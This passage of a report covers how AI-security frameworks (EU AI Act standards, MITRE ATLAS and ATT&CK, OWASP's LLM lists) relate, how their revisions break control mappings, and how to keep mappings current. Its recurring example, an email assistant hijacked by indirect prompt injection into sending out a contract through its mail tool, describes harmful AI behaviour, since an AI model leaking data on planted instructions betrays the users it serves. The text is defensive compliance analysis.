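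A provider can show that it meets these requirements by following a *harmonised standard*, which a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a system complying with the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This *presumption of conformity* shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that disagrees has to show that the system falls short.

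A crosswalk creates no such presumption. If the provider of the screening system has implemented SP 800-53 and has a table linking its controls to articles of the Act, the table could help organise the technical documentation, but the provider would still have to argue from the evidence that it meets each requirement. The Alliance's "no gap" grade for 50 AICM controls doesn't create a presumption either.

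The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 isn't enough on its own, because the Commission considers its goals and definitions out of line with the quality management system that the Act requires. The Commission asked for a new standard, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the result, EN 18286, as the first published standard in support of the Act. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). A provider that follows EN 18286 therefore has a presumption of conformity for its quality management, but not for its cybersecurity.

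The mapping annexed to each harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal matters legally. It links the EU AI Act's requirements to the standard's clauses, so a provider can see which requirements the standard is meant to cover. By contrast, the official overview of how the Act's standards relate to one another, described in StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, will not lead to a presumption of conformity.

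### The draft cybersecurity standard

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), which supports the Act's cybersecurity requirements in Article 15(5), is still a draft, dated May 2026. DIN (2026), Germany's standards body, lists a public enquiry that ran until 15 July, and no outcome seems to be public yet. Under a temporary rule described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that does well in the enquiry can skip the formal vote, and the drafters address comments in the next version. That would save time, but the Commission would still have to assess the standard and cite it.

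The draft covers only cybersecurity specific to AI and leaves the protection of ordinary servers and networks to other standards. Most of SP 800-53 would therefore have no counterpart in it. These gaps would result from the draft's scope and would not indicate the quality of the controls.

The drafters group measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws by whether they prevent, detect, respond to, resolve or control an attack. "Control" here means a measure that limits the consequences, whereas in SP 800-53 any safeguard is a control. Software that matched the two documents by vocabulary would probably confuse the two meanings.

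The draft defines direct and indirect prompt injection separately, as NIST does in AI 100-2. But it covers threats to generative AI in only about one page, while each of the five other groups has its own set of measures. It may therefore give providers of systems built on language models little help with the attack they worry about most. The draft also lets a provider use alternative measures where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, as long as the provider justifies them in the technical documentation, so two providers could both follow the standard with quite different safeguards.

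The EU has postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems, which leaves some time to finish this work. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III and August 2028 for the remaining high-risk systems.

In the meantime, a buyer could mistake EN 304 223, a European Standard on securing AI, for the missing standard. Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* reports its publication. EN 304 223 is separate from prEN 18282, and following a European Standard doesn't by itself give a presumption of conformity with the Act. A provider that has to prepare now can use the list of threats in the prEN 18282 draft to organise its tests and records, but it can't yet claim a presumption of conformity for cybersecurity by doing what the draft says.

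## What breaks when a framework is revised

A provider that arranges its test records around the May draft of prEN 18282 will probably have to rearrange them, since the drafters still have comments to address. Finished frameworks change too. Each row of a mapping is a judgement about specific versions of two texts, so when a publisher revises either one, somebody has to check whether the row is still correct.

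### Seven kinds of change

Software can detect some kinds of revision much more easily than others.

| Change | What happens to an existing link | Documented case | What a script can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | It stays valid, but a closer match may now exist | Fifteen new entries in ATLAS data release 5.0.0 | The new identifiers |
| Deletion | It leads to nothing current | Model Theft, which OWASP dropped from its LLM list in 2025 | The missing identifier |
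| Split | It may hold for only one of the parts | Defense Evasion in ATT&CK, now Stealth and Defense Impairment | Little, unless the publisher records the split |
| Merger | Links to several old entries now belong to one | T1562 and two of its sub-techniques in ATT&CK, now T1685 | The missing identifiers, and the new one if the publisher names it |
| Renumbering | The content is right but the identifier is dead | Default Credentials in ATT&CK's section on industrial systems | Everything, if the publisher names the successor |
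| Renaming | The identifier works, but a search for the old name fails | LLM Plugin Compromise in ATLAS, now AI Agent Tool Invocation | The new name |
| Change of meaning under the same identifier | It looks sound and may be false | TA0005 in ATT&CK | That the text has changed, but not whether the change matters |

MITRE provides more machine-readable detail about revisions than most publishers do. In its notes for version 19 of ATT&CK, MITRE calls an entry *revoked* if another entry replaces it, *deprecated* if nothing does, and *deleted* if it has been removed from the data. Each entry also has its own version number. A larger revision changes it from 1.0 to 2.0 and a smaller one from 1.0 to 1.1, but correcting a typo or web link doesn't change it. MITRE publishes the full list of changes as JSON, so a script can find every row of a mapping that uses a revoked technique, look up the replacement,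 and list the rows whose entries have a new version number.

The script can't determine whether the new text changes the relationship the mapper would assign. Replacing one word, such as "users" with "individuals", can change that relationship from "equal" to "subset of", while a complete rewrite may not affect it.

Even a removal may not be final. In October 2026, MITRE restored a technique for mobile phones, Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means, last included in version 11 from 2022. A team that had deleted its rows for this technique would have to map it again.

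### New and renamed techniques in ATLAS

In September 2025, MITRE added seven techniques and eight sub-techniques to ATLAS in data release 5.0.0, most of them about agents, bringing the total to 112 entries. A mapping that covered all 97 earlier entries would have dropped from 100% to 87% coverage, even with no changes to its rows.

New techniques can also leave a correct link less specific than it could be. One addition, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, describes what the hijacked email assistant did with the contract. A tester who found the same leak a year earlier would have had to file it under a more general technique. That older link still works, so a check for broken links would not flag it, and only someone who read the new entries would think to change it. MITRE also added Triggered as a sub-technique of LLM Prompt Injection, which left a gap in any mapping that covered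 only the direct and indirect forms.

In the same release, MITRE renamed LLM Plugin Compromise as AI Agent Tool Invocation. The identifier stayed AML.T0053, so the change breaks only mappings that rely on the name.

The new name also suggests a different attack. Compromising a plugin means taking it over or exploiting a flaw in it, whereas an attacker who invokes a tool may use it just as its developers intended. The email assistant's mail tool was working correctly when it sent the contract. A mapper who had only the old name might have chosen controls for vetting third-party code, which would not have stopped the leak. A name change is therefore a good reason to reread an entry, even when its identifier is the same.

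### The split of Defense Evasion

ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic covered everything intruders did to avoid detection. In version 19, released on 28 April 2026, MITRE split it into two tactics. *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Positive Technologies, gives the new identifiers. Stealth (TA0005) covers attackers who blend in with normal activity while the security tools keep running, and Defense Impairment (TA0112) covers those who switch the tools off or tamper with logs.

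TA0005 used to identify all of Defense Evasion. Suppose a company had linked TA0005 to a control that protects logs from tampering. The link was reasonable in March, but since April it has connected the control to Stealth, when it belongs under Defense Impairment. A script that looks for missing identifiers won't report this, because TA0005 still exists. A script that compares names will flag it, but a person has to decide where the control belongs. Some techniques now appear under both tactics, so a control will sometimes belong under both.

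ATLAS has its own Defense Evasion tactic, which refers to TA0005 in ATT&CK. MITRE's ATLAS data file for July still used the old name. The reference was correct when MITRE wrote it, but TA0005 now covers only half of the original subject.

MITRE also reorganised the techniques. It revoked Impair Defenses (T1562) and, according to Positive Technologies, merged it and two of its sub-techniques, T1562.001 and T1562.006, into a new technique, Disable or Modify Tools (T1685). The other sub-techniques got new identifiers. A script can safely replace T1562.001 with T1685 if the link only has to keep working. A row for T1562 itself is harder to update because the mapper may have meant any of its sub-techniques, including ones that MITRE moved elsewhere, and the row won't show which.

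The changes to the industrial section were simpler. MITRE revoked nine techniques and made each a sub-technique under one of five parents. Default Credentials, for example, is now a sub-technique of Insecure Credentials. A script can match all nine to their replacements, but a person should probably check the change from Spoof Reporting Message to Unauthorized Message: Reporting Message, because an unauthorised message isn't necessarily false.

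MITRE published a crosswalk from the old entries to the new ones in two machine-readable formats. Anyone who uses it to update an older mapping is chaining two mappings, with the usual risks.

A program can work out part of the answer from set-theory relationships. The table below starts from an entry A with a known relationship to an entry X in another framework. The assumptions are that the publisher only rearranges content, that each part of a split covers less than A, and that whatever merges with A adds content that A lacked.

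| A's relationship to X | Each part after A splits | The new entry after A merges with another |
|---|---|---|
| Subset | Subset | Anything except none |
| Equal | Subset | Superset |
| Superset | Anything | Superset |
| Intersects | Subset, intersects or none | Superset or intersects |
| None | None | Superset, intersects or none |

Five of the ten results are certain, so a program could fill them in, but a person has to read the text to determine the other five. Publishers also rarely only rearrange content, since a split is a chance to rewrite both halves, and once they do, none of the results is certain.

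Links from techniques to controls have no such rules. A control that may prevent T1562.001 may also help against the broader T1685, but how much depends on what else T1685 covers.

### OWASP's reordered list

OWASP numbers its risks by rank, so a new ranking gives old numbers to different risks. Of the ten entries in its LLM list, only Prompt Injection kept both its number and its name between the 2023 and 2025 editions.

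| 2023 edition | Nearest entry in the 2025 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | LLM01 Prompt Injection | Same number and name |
| LLM02 Insecure Output Handling | LLM05 Improper Output Handling | Renumbered and renamed |
| LLM03 Training Data Poisoning | LLM04 Data and Model Poisoning | Renumbered and broadened |
| LLM04 Model Denial of Service | LLM10 Unbounded Consumption | Renumbered and broadened |
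| LLM05 Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | LLM03 Supply Chain | Renumbered and renamed |
| LLM06 Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | Renumbered |
| LLM07 Insecure Plugin Design | None | Dropped as a separate entry |
| LLM08 Excessive Agency | LLM06 Excessive Agency | Renumbered |
| LLM09 Overreliance | LLM09 Misinformation | Same number, different emphasis |
| LLM10 Model Theft | None | Dropped as a separate entry |
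| None | LLM07 System Prompt Leakage | New |
| None | LLM08 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | New |

The full identifiers include the year, and a mapping that keeps it is out of date but still correct for the edition it cites. People often leave the year off. The 2025 list reuses all ten short numbers, so an old mapping still looks valid, but eight of the numbers refer to different risks than they did in 2023. For example, a row linking LLM06 to encryption made sense in 2023, when LLM06 was the disclosure of sensitive information. A reader using the 2025 list would think the row recommends encryption for an agent with too many permissions. OWASP changed the rankings again in the edition it published in August 2026.

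LLM09 kept its number when it changed from Overreliance to Misinformation, but its focus shifted. The old entry is about people trusting a model too much, while the new one starts from the model's false output. A company that had mapped LLM09 to staff training would need to ask whether it also has a way to check what the model produces.

The 2023 edition of NIST's AI 100-2, which came out in January 2024, had no index of attack identifiers, so mappers had to cite attacks by name or section. A script therefore has no identifiers to compare between that edition and the 2025 one. Matching by name is unreliable because names can change, as when "abuse" in the 2023 edition became "misuse" in the 2025 edition. The draft successor also has a new document number, SP 2400-102, so a search for later editions of AI 100-2 could miss it.

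### From "AI" to "SI"

The change from "AI" to "SI" has affected far more text than any of these revisions but has so far changed no controls. President Trump's order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), covers websites, reports, policy documents and other material that isn't law, but agencies don't have to rewrite anything issued before it.

The order uses the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, as Giella reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the US medical research agency, reprints that definition but replaces "Artificial" with "[Super]". Under NIST's rules for comparing entries, the two versions are equal in meaning, though they only intersect in wording.

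NIST's pages now use both "AI" and "SI". NIST renamed its overlay project on 20 October but left earlier documents unchanged, so the project page lists a use case for "SI Agent Systems" and also offers an outline titled "Securing AI Systems". NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that got its current title this autumn, still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

This causes several problems for anyone who searches or matches text. The simplest is that a search for "AI agent" misses the new use case, and a search for "SI agent" misses everything older. Searching for both terms solves this problem.

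The abbreviation causes more trouble because SP 800-53 already uses SI for its System and Information Integrity family. An overlay for SI systems will include controls such as SI-3 and SI-10, so a search for "SI" will return both uses. NIST also publishes guidance on the SI units of measurement. A script that changed every "SI" to "AI" would turn SI-10 into AI-10, which doesn't exist. Changing every "AI" to "SI" would damage titles such as "AI RMF".

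People have already applied the new term to older documents. *The government stops saying AI* (2026), published by Inside the Suits, a small site that tracks the change, found that the White House fact sheet on the order refers to a "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" from March 2026, six months before the order. Someone who searches for that title may not find the document.

Websites also change without a new version number. According to Inside the Suits, the government's AI.gov site used "AI" 45 times on 2 October and never used "Super Intelligence". By 29 October it didn't use "AI" at all. A tool that watches pages for changes would have flagged almost every paragraph. The links would still be sound, unlike with TA0005, where a link can go wrong while the identifier looks fine. A reviewer who has dismissed forty such false alarms may well miss a real problem.

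False matches are also likely, because "superintelligence" already had another meaning. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of a bill in Congress, uses the word for systems that match or exceed human abilities across many domains, or that could disempower humanity. An ordinary email assistant is "Super Intelligence" under the order but falls far short of the bill's definition. Software that compares texts by meaning would probably rate a NIST overlay and the bill as more similar than they are, especially if its training predates the order.

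Spelling doesn't reliably separate the two meanings. The order writes "Super Intelligence" and the technology industry usually writes "superintelligence", but the summary of Dickey's article on the order uses the single word for the government's term. A list of equivalent terms should therefore specify the publisher and dates each entry applies to. In documents that US agencies have written since 29 September 2026, "Super Intelligence" means what "AI" meant before.

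That rule may not last. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition, and none seems to have become public by early December. Giella reports that Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to keep "AI" and reserve the new term for models at or near superintelligence. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". If Congress adopted a narrower definition, the same two words would mean one thing in a NIST document from 2026 and another in a later one, and the list of equivalents would start to produce errors.

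Companies outside government will encounter both terms for some time. Dickey says contracts, supplier questionnaires and state laws may continue to use "AI" while federal material uses "SI". The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, adds international industry standards and companies' own compliance programmes to that list. A mapping between a new NIST overlay and ISO/IEC 42001 would use "SI" on one side and "AI" on the other.

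### How old the published mappings are

Some of the mappings described earlier are already well behind the frameworks they cite. SAFE-AI dates from April 2025, so it can't include the fifteen entries that MITRE added to ATLAS that September, or anything since. At most 97 of the roughly 170 techniques and sub-techniques that EC-Council counted in 2026 existed when SAFE-AI came out. The rest, over two fifths of the total, include most of what ATLAS has on agents. The company with the email assistant can still use SAFE-AI's row for indirect prompt injection, but it won't find a row based on the newer technique for leaks through an agent's tools.

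IBM's 2025 AI Risk Atlas paper links hallucination to Overreliance, an entry in OWASP's 2023 list. OWASP had released a new edition in November 2024, so the link was already one edition behind when the paper appeared. It has been two behind since another edition came out in August 2026. Changing the link to Misinformation would probably improve it, because that entry is closer to hallucination than Overreliance was.

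The vendor page that advertises 79% coverage of the AI Controls Matrix is behind as well, though only by four controls.

### How many reviews a year

How quickly a mapping goes out of date depends mostly on its fastest-changing framework. From 2021 to 2024, MITRE listed three or four ATLAS updates a year, some only to the website. ATLAS has since moved to monthly releases, as Cunningham and Dotter reported in May. ATT&CK has main releases in April and October, with smaller ones in between.

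The slower frameworks go years between major revisions. NIST published Revision 4 of SP 800-53 in 2013 and Revision 5 in 2020, and has made minor releases since, including one in 2023 and one in 2025. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years but may leave them unchanged. It published editions of ISO/IEC 27001 in 2005, 2013 and 2022.

These intervals give a rough estimate for a set of ten frameworks. Some rates are guesses, particularly those for the agentic list and the AI Controls Matrix, which are too new to have a pattern of revisions.

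| Frameworks | Assumed interval for each | Releases a year |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 1 month | 12 |
| ATT&CK | 6 months | 2 |
| AI Controls Matrix | 1 year | 1 |
| OWASP LLM list, OWASP agentic list, NIST AI 100-2 | 18 months | 2 in total |
| SP 800-53 | 2 years, counting minor releases | 0.5 |
| AI RMF, CSF, ISO/IEC 42001 | 5 years | 0.6 in total |
| All ten | | About 18 |

If the ten frameworks are mapped in pairs, each has nine mappings, and all nine need review whenever that framework has a new release. With about 18 releases a year, that comes to about 163 reviews (calculated from the unrounded release count). If the frameworks are mapped through a hub, each release affects only one mapping, so the total is about 18. ATLAS accounts for two thirds of the reviews either way. If it had four releases a year, the totals would be about 91 reviews with paired mappings and 10 with a hub.

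A hub is also revised, and each revision could affect all ten mappings. Two revisions a year would add 20 reviews, for a total of 38. The hub would lose its advantage only if it were revised more than 14 times a year.

Reviews also differ in size. A monthly ATLAS release may change a handful of entries, while a framework that is revised less often tends to change a lot at once. When ISO revised ISO/IEC 27002 in 2022, it reduced 114 controls to 93 and renumbered them all. Reviewing a revision like that could take longer than reviewing a year of ATLAS updates.

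Suppose the company with the email assistant keeps only three of the 45 pairs: ATLAS with SP 800-53, ATLAS with OWASP's LLM list, and SP 800-53 with the AI RMF. At the same rates, it would have about 26 reviews a year, 24 of them because of ATLAS. Mapping those four frameworks to a hub would halve the total to about 13, but someone would still have to reread the pairs that the company's engineers rely on.

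## Ways of keeping mappings current

The company with the email assistant would do about 26 reviews a year for three pairs of frameworks, and would spend much of its time finding out whether anything relevant had changed. The easiest remedies speed up that check. More ambitious ones move the work to the people who revise the frameworks, or try to make the frameworks more alike.

### Recording versions in a machine-readable format

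To tell whether a row is out of date, a reviewer needs to know which release of each framework the mapper read. The mapper can record this in seconds. Farinha lists the version of each of the 31 sources in the AppSec Core study, so readers can see that several, including SP 800-53 and MITRE's list of weaknesses, have since been updated. The mappings to those sources still refer to the older versions, though, because recording a version doesn't update a mapping.

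Software can use this information only if it is always in the same place. MITRE publishes ATT&CK in STIX, a standard format for sharing threat information. Every STIX object has a permanent identifier and the date it was last modified, and it can also have a flag that marks it as revoked. NIST's equivalent for controls is OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, which can represent a catalogue such as SP 800-53 in XML, JSON or YAML.

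OSCAL's format for mappings is fairly new. NIST took it out of version 1.1.0 before release. According to the release notes from OSCAL (2025), version 1.2.0 finally added it in December 2025, and NIST's *Control Mapping Model v1.2.3 XML Format Index* shows that it is still part of the standard. A mapping file has three main parts:

- *Metadata*: the title, version and publication date of the mapping itself.
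- *Provenance*: how somebody made the mapping, who is responsible for it, its status and a confidence score.
- *Mapping*: links to the two catalogues, then the rows, each with its own identifier and a set-theory relationship.

In the sample file in NIST's *OSCAL Control Layer*, a web address identifies each catalogue. The mapper should use the address of a fixed release, because an address for "the latest version" will keep working after a revision but lead to text that nobody has compared.

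A small revision to a control can change its mappings. In the same sample, one control reads "Implement TLS", a protocol that encrypts network traffic, and another reads "Implement TLS version 1.2 or above". NIST calls the first a subset of the second when comparing their wording, but a superset when comparing their effect, because four versions of TLS satisfy the first and only two satisfy the second. If the publisher of the first control added "version 1.2 or above", the rows for wording and effect would both have to change to "equal". A script could find those rows by the control's identifier, but somebody would still have to work out the new values.

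NIST considers comparison by wording the method best suited to automation. It is also the method most sensitive to harmless edits, such as the switch from "AI" to "SI".

For attacks on AI systems, OSCAL has the same gap as NIST's older templates. Its six relationship values all describe shared content, so AML.T0051 and SI-10 would get "no-relationship". STIX has a standard "mitigates" relationship, which fits that pair better, but it has no standard set-theory types. A team that maps both attacks and controls would probably need both formats.

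NIST also tells users of the format not to infer anything from what a mapping leaves out, which matters most when a framework gains new entries.

### Comparing versions automatically

Bergeron and Robbins (2025), in *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID*, describe two tools from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense that find the affected rows. ATT&CK Sync is a website where a user picks two versions of ATT&CK and gets a detailed list of the differences. The Mappings Editor, a public beta when they wrote in November 2025, applies those differences to a particular mapping:

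1. The analyst uploads an existing mapping.
2. The analyst selects the ATT&CK version to update to.
3. The Editor flags every row whose ATT&CK entry has changed.
4. The analyst hides the other rows.
5. For each flagged row, a "Problem Pane" shows changes to the technique's identifier, name, description or mitigations.
6. The analyst rereads the row, corrects it if necessary, updates its status and moves on.

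The check on mitigations is particularly useful because the Center's analysts used ATT&CK's mitigations to choose SP 800-53 controls. When a technique gains a mitigation, they may need to add a control that they had no reason to consider before.

Bergeron and Robbins expect the tools to save time but give no measurements. The saving comes from finding changes faster, since a person still has to decide whether a changed description affects the relationship. A new technique has no row in the mapping to flag, so the analyst has to look for it in the list from ATT&CK Sync. The flags cover only changes to ATT&CK, so a revision of SP 800-53 would need a separate check.

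MITRE doesn't seem to offer an equivalent for ATLAS, where monthly releases would make one more valuable. A team can build a modest substitute, because MITRE publishes the ATLAS data as a file with each release. A script would compare the release named in the mapping with the newest one and print four lists:

- mapped identifiers that have disappeared
- mapped entries with a new name, description or set of mitigations
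- new sub-techniques under a mapped technique
- all other new entries

The list of new sub-techniques would have shown the addition of Triggered to LLM Prompt Injection, which a check for broken links misses. In most months, the company would probably only have to read a page or two of differences for its ATLAS review.

### Putting CRE codes inside the standards

Outsiders still have to repair the mapping, however good the comparison is. OpenCRE's developers wanted publishers to do this instead, by putting the code of a common requirement next to each entry in their documents. Klein Breteler explains why using OWASP's Top 10 list of web risks, which OWASP rearranged between the 2017 and 2021 editions. An OpenCRE editor could fix ten links by hand every few years, but couldn't do the same for forty standards. If the entries include the codes, software can find them in each new edition and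 rebuild the links.

A code placed beside an entry stays with it when the list is renumbered. If OWASP had put one beside Sensitive Information Disclosure in its 2023 list, the link would have survived the entry's move from LLM06 to LLM02 without anyone updating it. When a publisher splits an entry, its editors can decide which part keeps the code, and they know better than an outside mapper what they meant. But an editor who rewrites an entry and forgets about the code leaves a wrong link that looks recently confirmed.

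Klein Breteler reported in June 2022 that the feature didn't work yet, because publishers hadn't added the codes. OWASP SAMM has since added an OpenCRE link for every stream. The link is at the top of the references in the stream's "team guidance", a Google document, so a program that searched only the model's text would miss it.

The SAMM team can also maintain only its own links to OpenCRE. In its announcement, the team follows the link for threat assessment through OpenCRE to entry A.14.2.5 of ISO/IEC 27001. That number is from the 2013 edition, and ISO replaced the numbering in 2022.

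Outside OWASP, publishers have fairly weak reasons to add OpenCRE codes. Klein Breteler suggests that they could refer to one another's documents instead of covering every subject themselves. That would help them, but readers who work with several frameworks would get most of the benefit. The publisher has to learn OpenCRE's topics, choose among them and check the choices at every revision. ISO would also need its committees to agree, and it sells its standards, so outside software can't freely search them for codes. The codes become more useful as more publishers add them, so the first to add them gain the least. It probably helped that Rob van der Veer, who co-founded OpenCRE, also works on SAMM.

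Publishers can serve their readers more directly by writing mappings into their documents. OWASP expanded the mappings in the 2026 edition of its LLM list, which link it to NIST, ATLAS, MITRE's list of weaknesses and the agentic list. The editors can check these mappings at each new edition, but the ATLAS column may need review within a month.

The Open Source Security Foundation decided that in Gemara, its format for security catalogues, each catalogue's owner writes the links that explain its entries, such as which threats a control addresses. Anyone who wants to relate two independently written documents uses a separate mapping file, which records the direction and strength of each link. Publishers have less to do than with CRE codes, since they only maintain links they already understand. However, outsiders still have to maintain the links between frameworks, with the same updating problem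 as before.

### Coordinating while standards are being written

Publishers who start from the same text should need less mapping later. The OWASP AI Exchange describes its position as "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards", and lets anyone copy its material.

Getting that material into formal standards depended for a time on van der Veer personally, as a Dutch representative in the European working group on AI cybersecurity. OWASP applied for official liaison status in January 2024, and the national members approved it in a six-week vote. In *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary*, van der Veer (2024) told OWASP's board that OWASP pays about $700 a year for each working group. In return, it can read the group's documents, submit contributions and join meetings. Before the liaison, some participants had not always taken OWASP seriously, because it isn't an official standards body.

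The fee is trivial compared with the experts' time. Van der Veer had assembled 35 experts by then, and the OWASP AI Exchange credits 17 contributors with reviewing the EU standard in the summer of 2026.

The same working group liaises with ISO, so the Exchange's text could reach two standards:

- *ISO/IEC 27090*, on security threats to AI systems, is finished. ISO/IEC (2026) published it on 14 October, about four years after work began. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, it has about a page on each of at least a dozen threats, including prompt injection, and an annex that maps attacks to life-cycle stages and assets.
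- *prEN 18282*, the cybersecurity standard for the EU AI Act, is still a draft. An earlier draft went to the Commission and EU countries for consultation on 7 February 2025, as van der Veer (2025), in *OWASP's role in standardization*, reported. The public enquiry opened fifteen months later. The catalogue entry for the CEN-CENELEC draft gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date, but it also gives August 2025 as the due date for the enquiry stage, so January may be optimistic.

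The OWASP AI Exchange says that it shaped both standards, but how much of its text survived the committees is harder to establish.

A shared origin also doesn't keep documents aligned for long. ISO27001security estimates that an ISO standard takes three years or more to prepare, while the risks and controls for AI change daily. The Exchange can revise its pages at any time, so they will diverge from the published standards, and readers will still need a mapping between them. The European text may also change again soon, because the CEN-CENELEC committee will start preparing the next version immediately after publication if the draft skips its formal vote.

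The more serious objection is that a shared text can spread its mistakes to the documents that draw on it. If the Exchange omits a threat by mistake, the ISO and European standards might omit it too, and a reader could conclude that three groups of experts had considered it unimportant. A mapping between the documents would show that they agree, so it wouldn't reveal the omission.

ISO/IEC 27090 and the European draft share at least one such limit, although the Exchange may not be its source. ISO27001security criticises ISO/IEC 27090 for largely disregarding accidents, design flaws and insiders. The European draft defines cybersecurity in terms of malicious third parties, wording its drafters took from the AI Act. A colleague's training handout that accidentally redirects the email assistant might therefore fall outside both documents.

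Review by many national bodies should catch some mistakes that a small group of authors would miss, but outsiders can help only if they can see the process. In November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in this process.

MOSAIC, which stands for Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination (van der Veer, 2026, *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP*), is a looser form of coordination. SANS Institute describes a plan for members to share their scope, roadmaps and deliverables without setting up new committees. Mappers would benefit from advance notice of revisions, and publishers who keep writing their own texts are less likely to copy one another's errors. But the charter members listed in the Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce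 Industry Fragmentation* don't include MITRE, ISO or CEN-CENELEC, which leaves out both ATLAS and the European standards.

### Smaller units beneath the frameworks

If mappers could describe every entry in every framework as a set of small, standard units, software could compare the sets and work out how the entries relate. After a revision, someone would update the revised entry's units, and the software would recalculate that entry's links to all the other frameworks.

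*Atomic Security Concerns* (Houmani, 2026) proposes eleven candidate atomic units, such as Identity, Access, Secret and Evidence. A unit is atomic if breaking it down further would lose its security meaning, and it should recur in many concepts. Authentication, for example, combines Identity and Authenticity. Identity and access management combines those two with Privilege and Access, so it includes authentication.

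Eleven units seem too few to detect many revisions. Houmani gives multi-factor authentication the same two units as authentication in general. If a publisher changed "authenticate users" to "authenticate users with two factors", the requirement would become stricter but its set of units would stay the same. Accountability and non-repudiation also share one set, although they are different properties. The breakdowns also aren't fully consistent yet, since privileged access management has three units in one table and four in another.

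Houmani presents all this as a hypothesis and leaves validation, formal definitions and rules for combining units to future work. The examples show that familiar concepts can be described this way, but they don't show that two people would choose the same units for a control or that the resulting mappings would be correct.

AppSec Core is much more developed. Its 259 elements are larger and more specific than Houmani's units. They have four types: objectives that must be true, practices that achieve the objectives, mechanisms that implement the practices, and artefacts that provide evidence. Farinha never reuses an identifier, and every identifier from version 0 still exists in version 1.

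Farinha also has a rule for changing the model. Normally, at least three independent sources must point to the same gap, the content must be engineering practice, and no existing element may already cover it. Farinha has decided four proposals so far and accepted three. One added an objective for output encoding, which stops text on a web page from running as code. That proposal began with 69 items from five sources that fitted the existing elements poorly. Farinha then had to move 31 mapped rows to the new objective, so revising the shared layer also creates review work.

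The rule's weak point is the word "independent", which Farinha has not yet defined in writing. Farinha has counted separate projects from one publisher as separate sources. If the Exchange's text ends up in an ISO standard, a European standard and an OWASP guide, the same idea could be counted as three independent sources.

The evidence for AppSec Core is real but mostly concerns other questions:

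- In the twenty technical sources that Farinha mapped row by row, 75.7% of the rows with relevant content had a place in the model. Farinha recorded the rest as outside its scope, including 327 of the 1,196 controls and enhancements in SP 800-53.
- When a coding agent received requirements derived from the model and its companion manual, the share of security tests passed on one benchmark rose from 77.4% to 93.0%.

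The coding result suggests the content is useful to a program that writes software, but it doesn't show that mappings through AppSec Core are easier to maintain. About half of the mapped rows inherited their objective from a parent entry or section, and nobody independent has reviewed them. Farinha also says the links aren't meant as a crosswalk between the sources, so using the model as a hub goes beyond its purpose. A fair test would take two editions of one framework, update the mapping once through AppSec Core and once directly, and compare the hours and errors.

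### Costs and coverage of the five remedies

The costs in this table are rough judgements.

| Remedy | Who has to act | Cost | Revisions it deals with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded versions and standard formats | Each mapper, and publishers for the formats | Seconds per mapping, more to convert old files | None by itself, but it shows which editions the mapper compared |
| Automatic comparison | One tool builder, then a reviewer at each release | Low for ATT&CK, a small script for ATLAS | Finds deletions, renumbering, renaming and changed text; lists additions; leaves splits, mergers and changes of meaning to the reviewer |
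| CRE codes inside standards | Every publisher | Moderate, and it recurs at each revision | Renumbering and renaming; splits, mergers and changes of meaning if the editors update the codes |
| Coordinated drafting | Standards bodies and volunteer experts | High, over several years | Prevents some differences before publication, but detects nothing afterwards |
| Smaller units | A maintainer for the units, and mappers for every framework | Very high at the start | In theory splits, mergers and changes of meaning, if the units are fine enough; nobody has tested this |

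A single team can record framework versions and compare them automatically without anyone else's cooperation, but the comparison works only if the versions have been recorded. CRE codes and coordinated drafting depend on publishers, whose readers may never ask for either.

The company with the email assistant should start by adding release numbers to its three mappings and running a comparison script after each ATLAS release. It can then use the time it saves to review changes in meaning, starting with the rows for prompt injection and the assistant's tools, where a wrong control would harm the company most.
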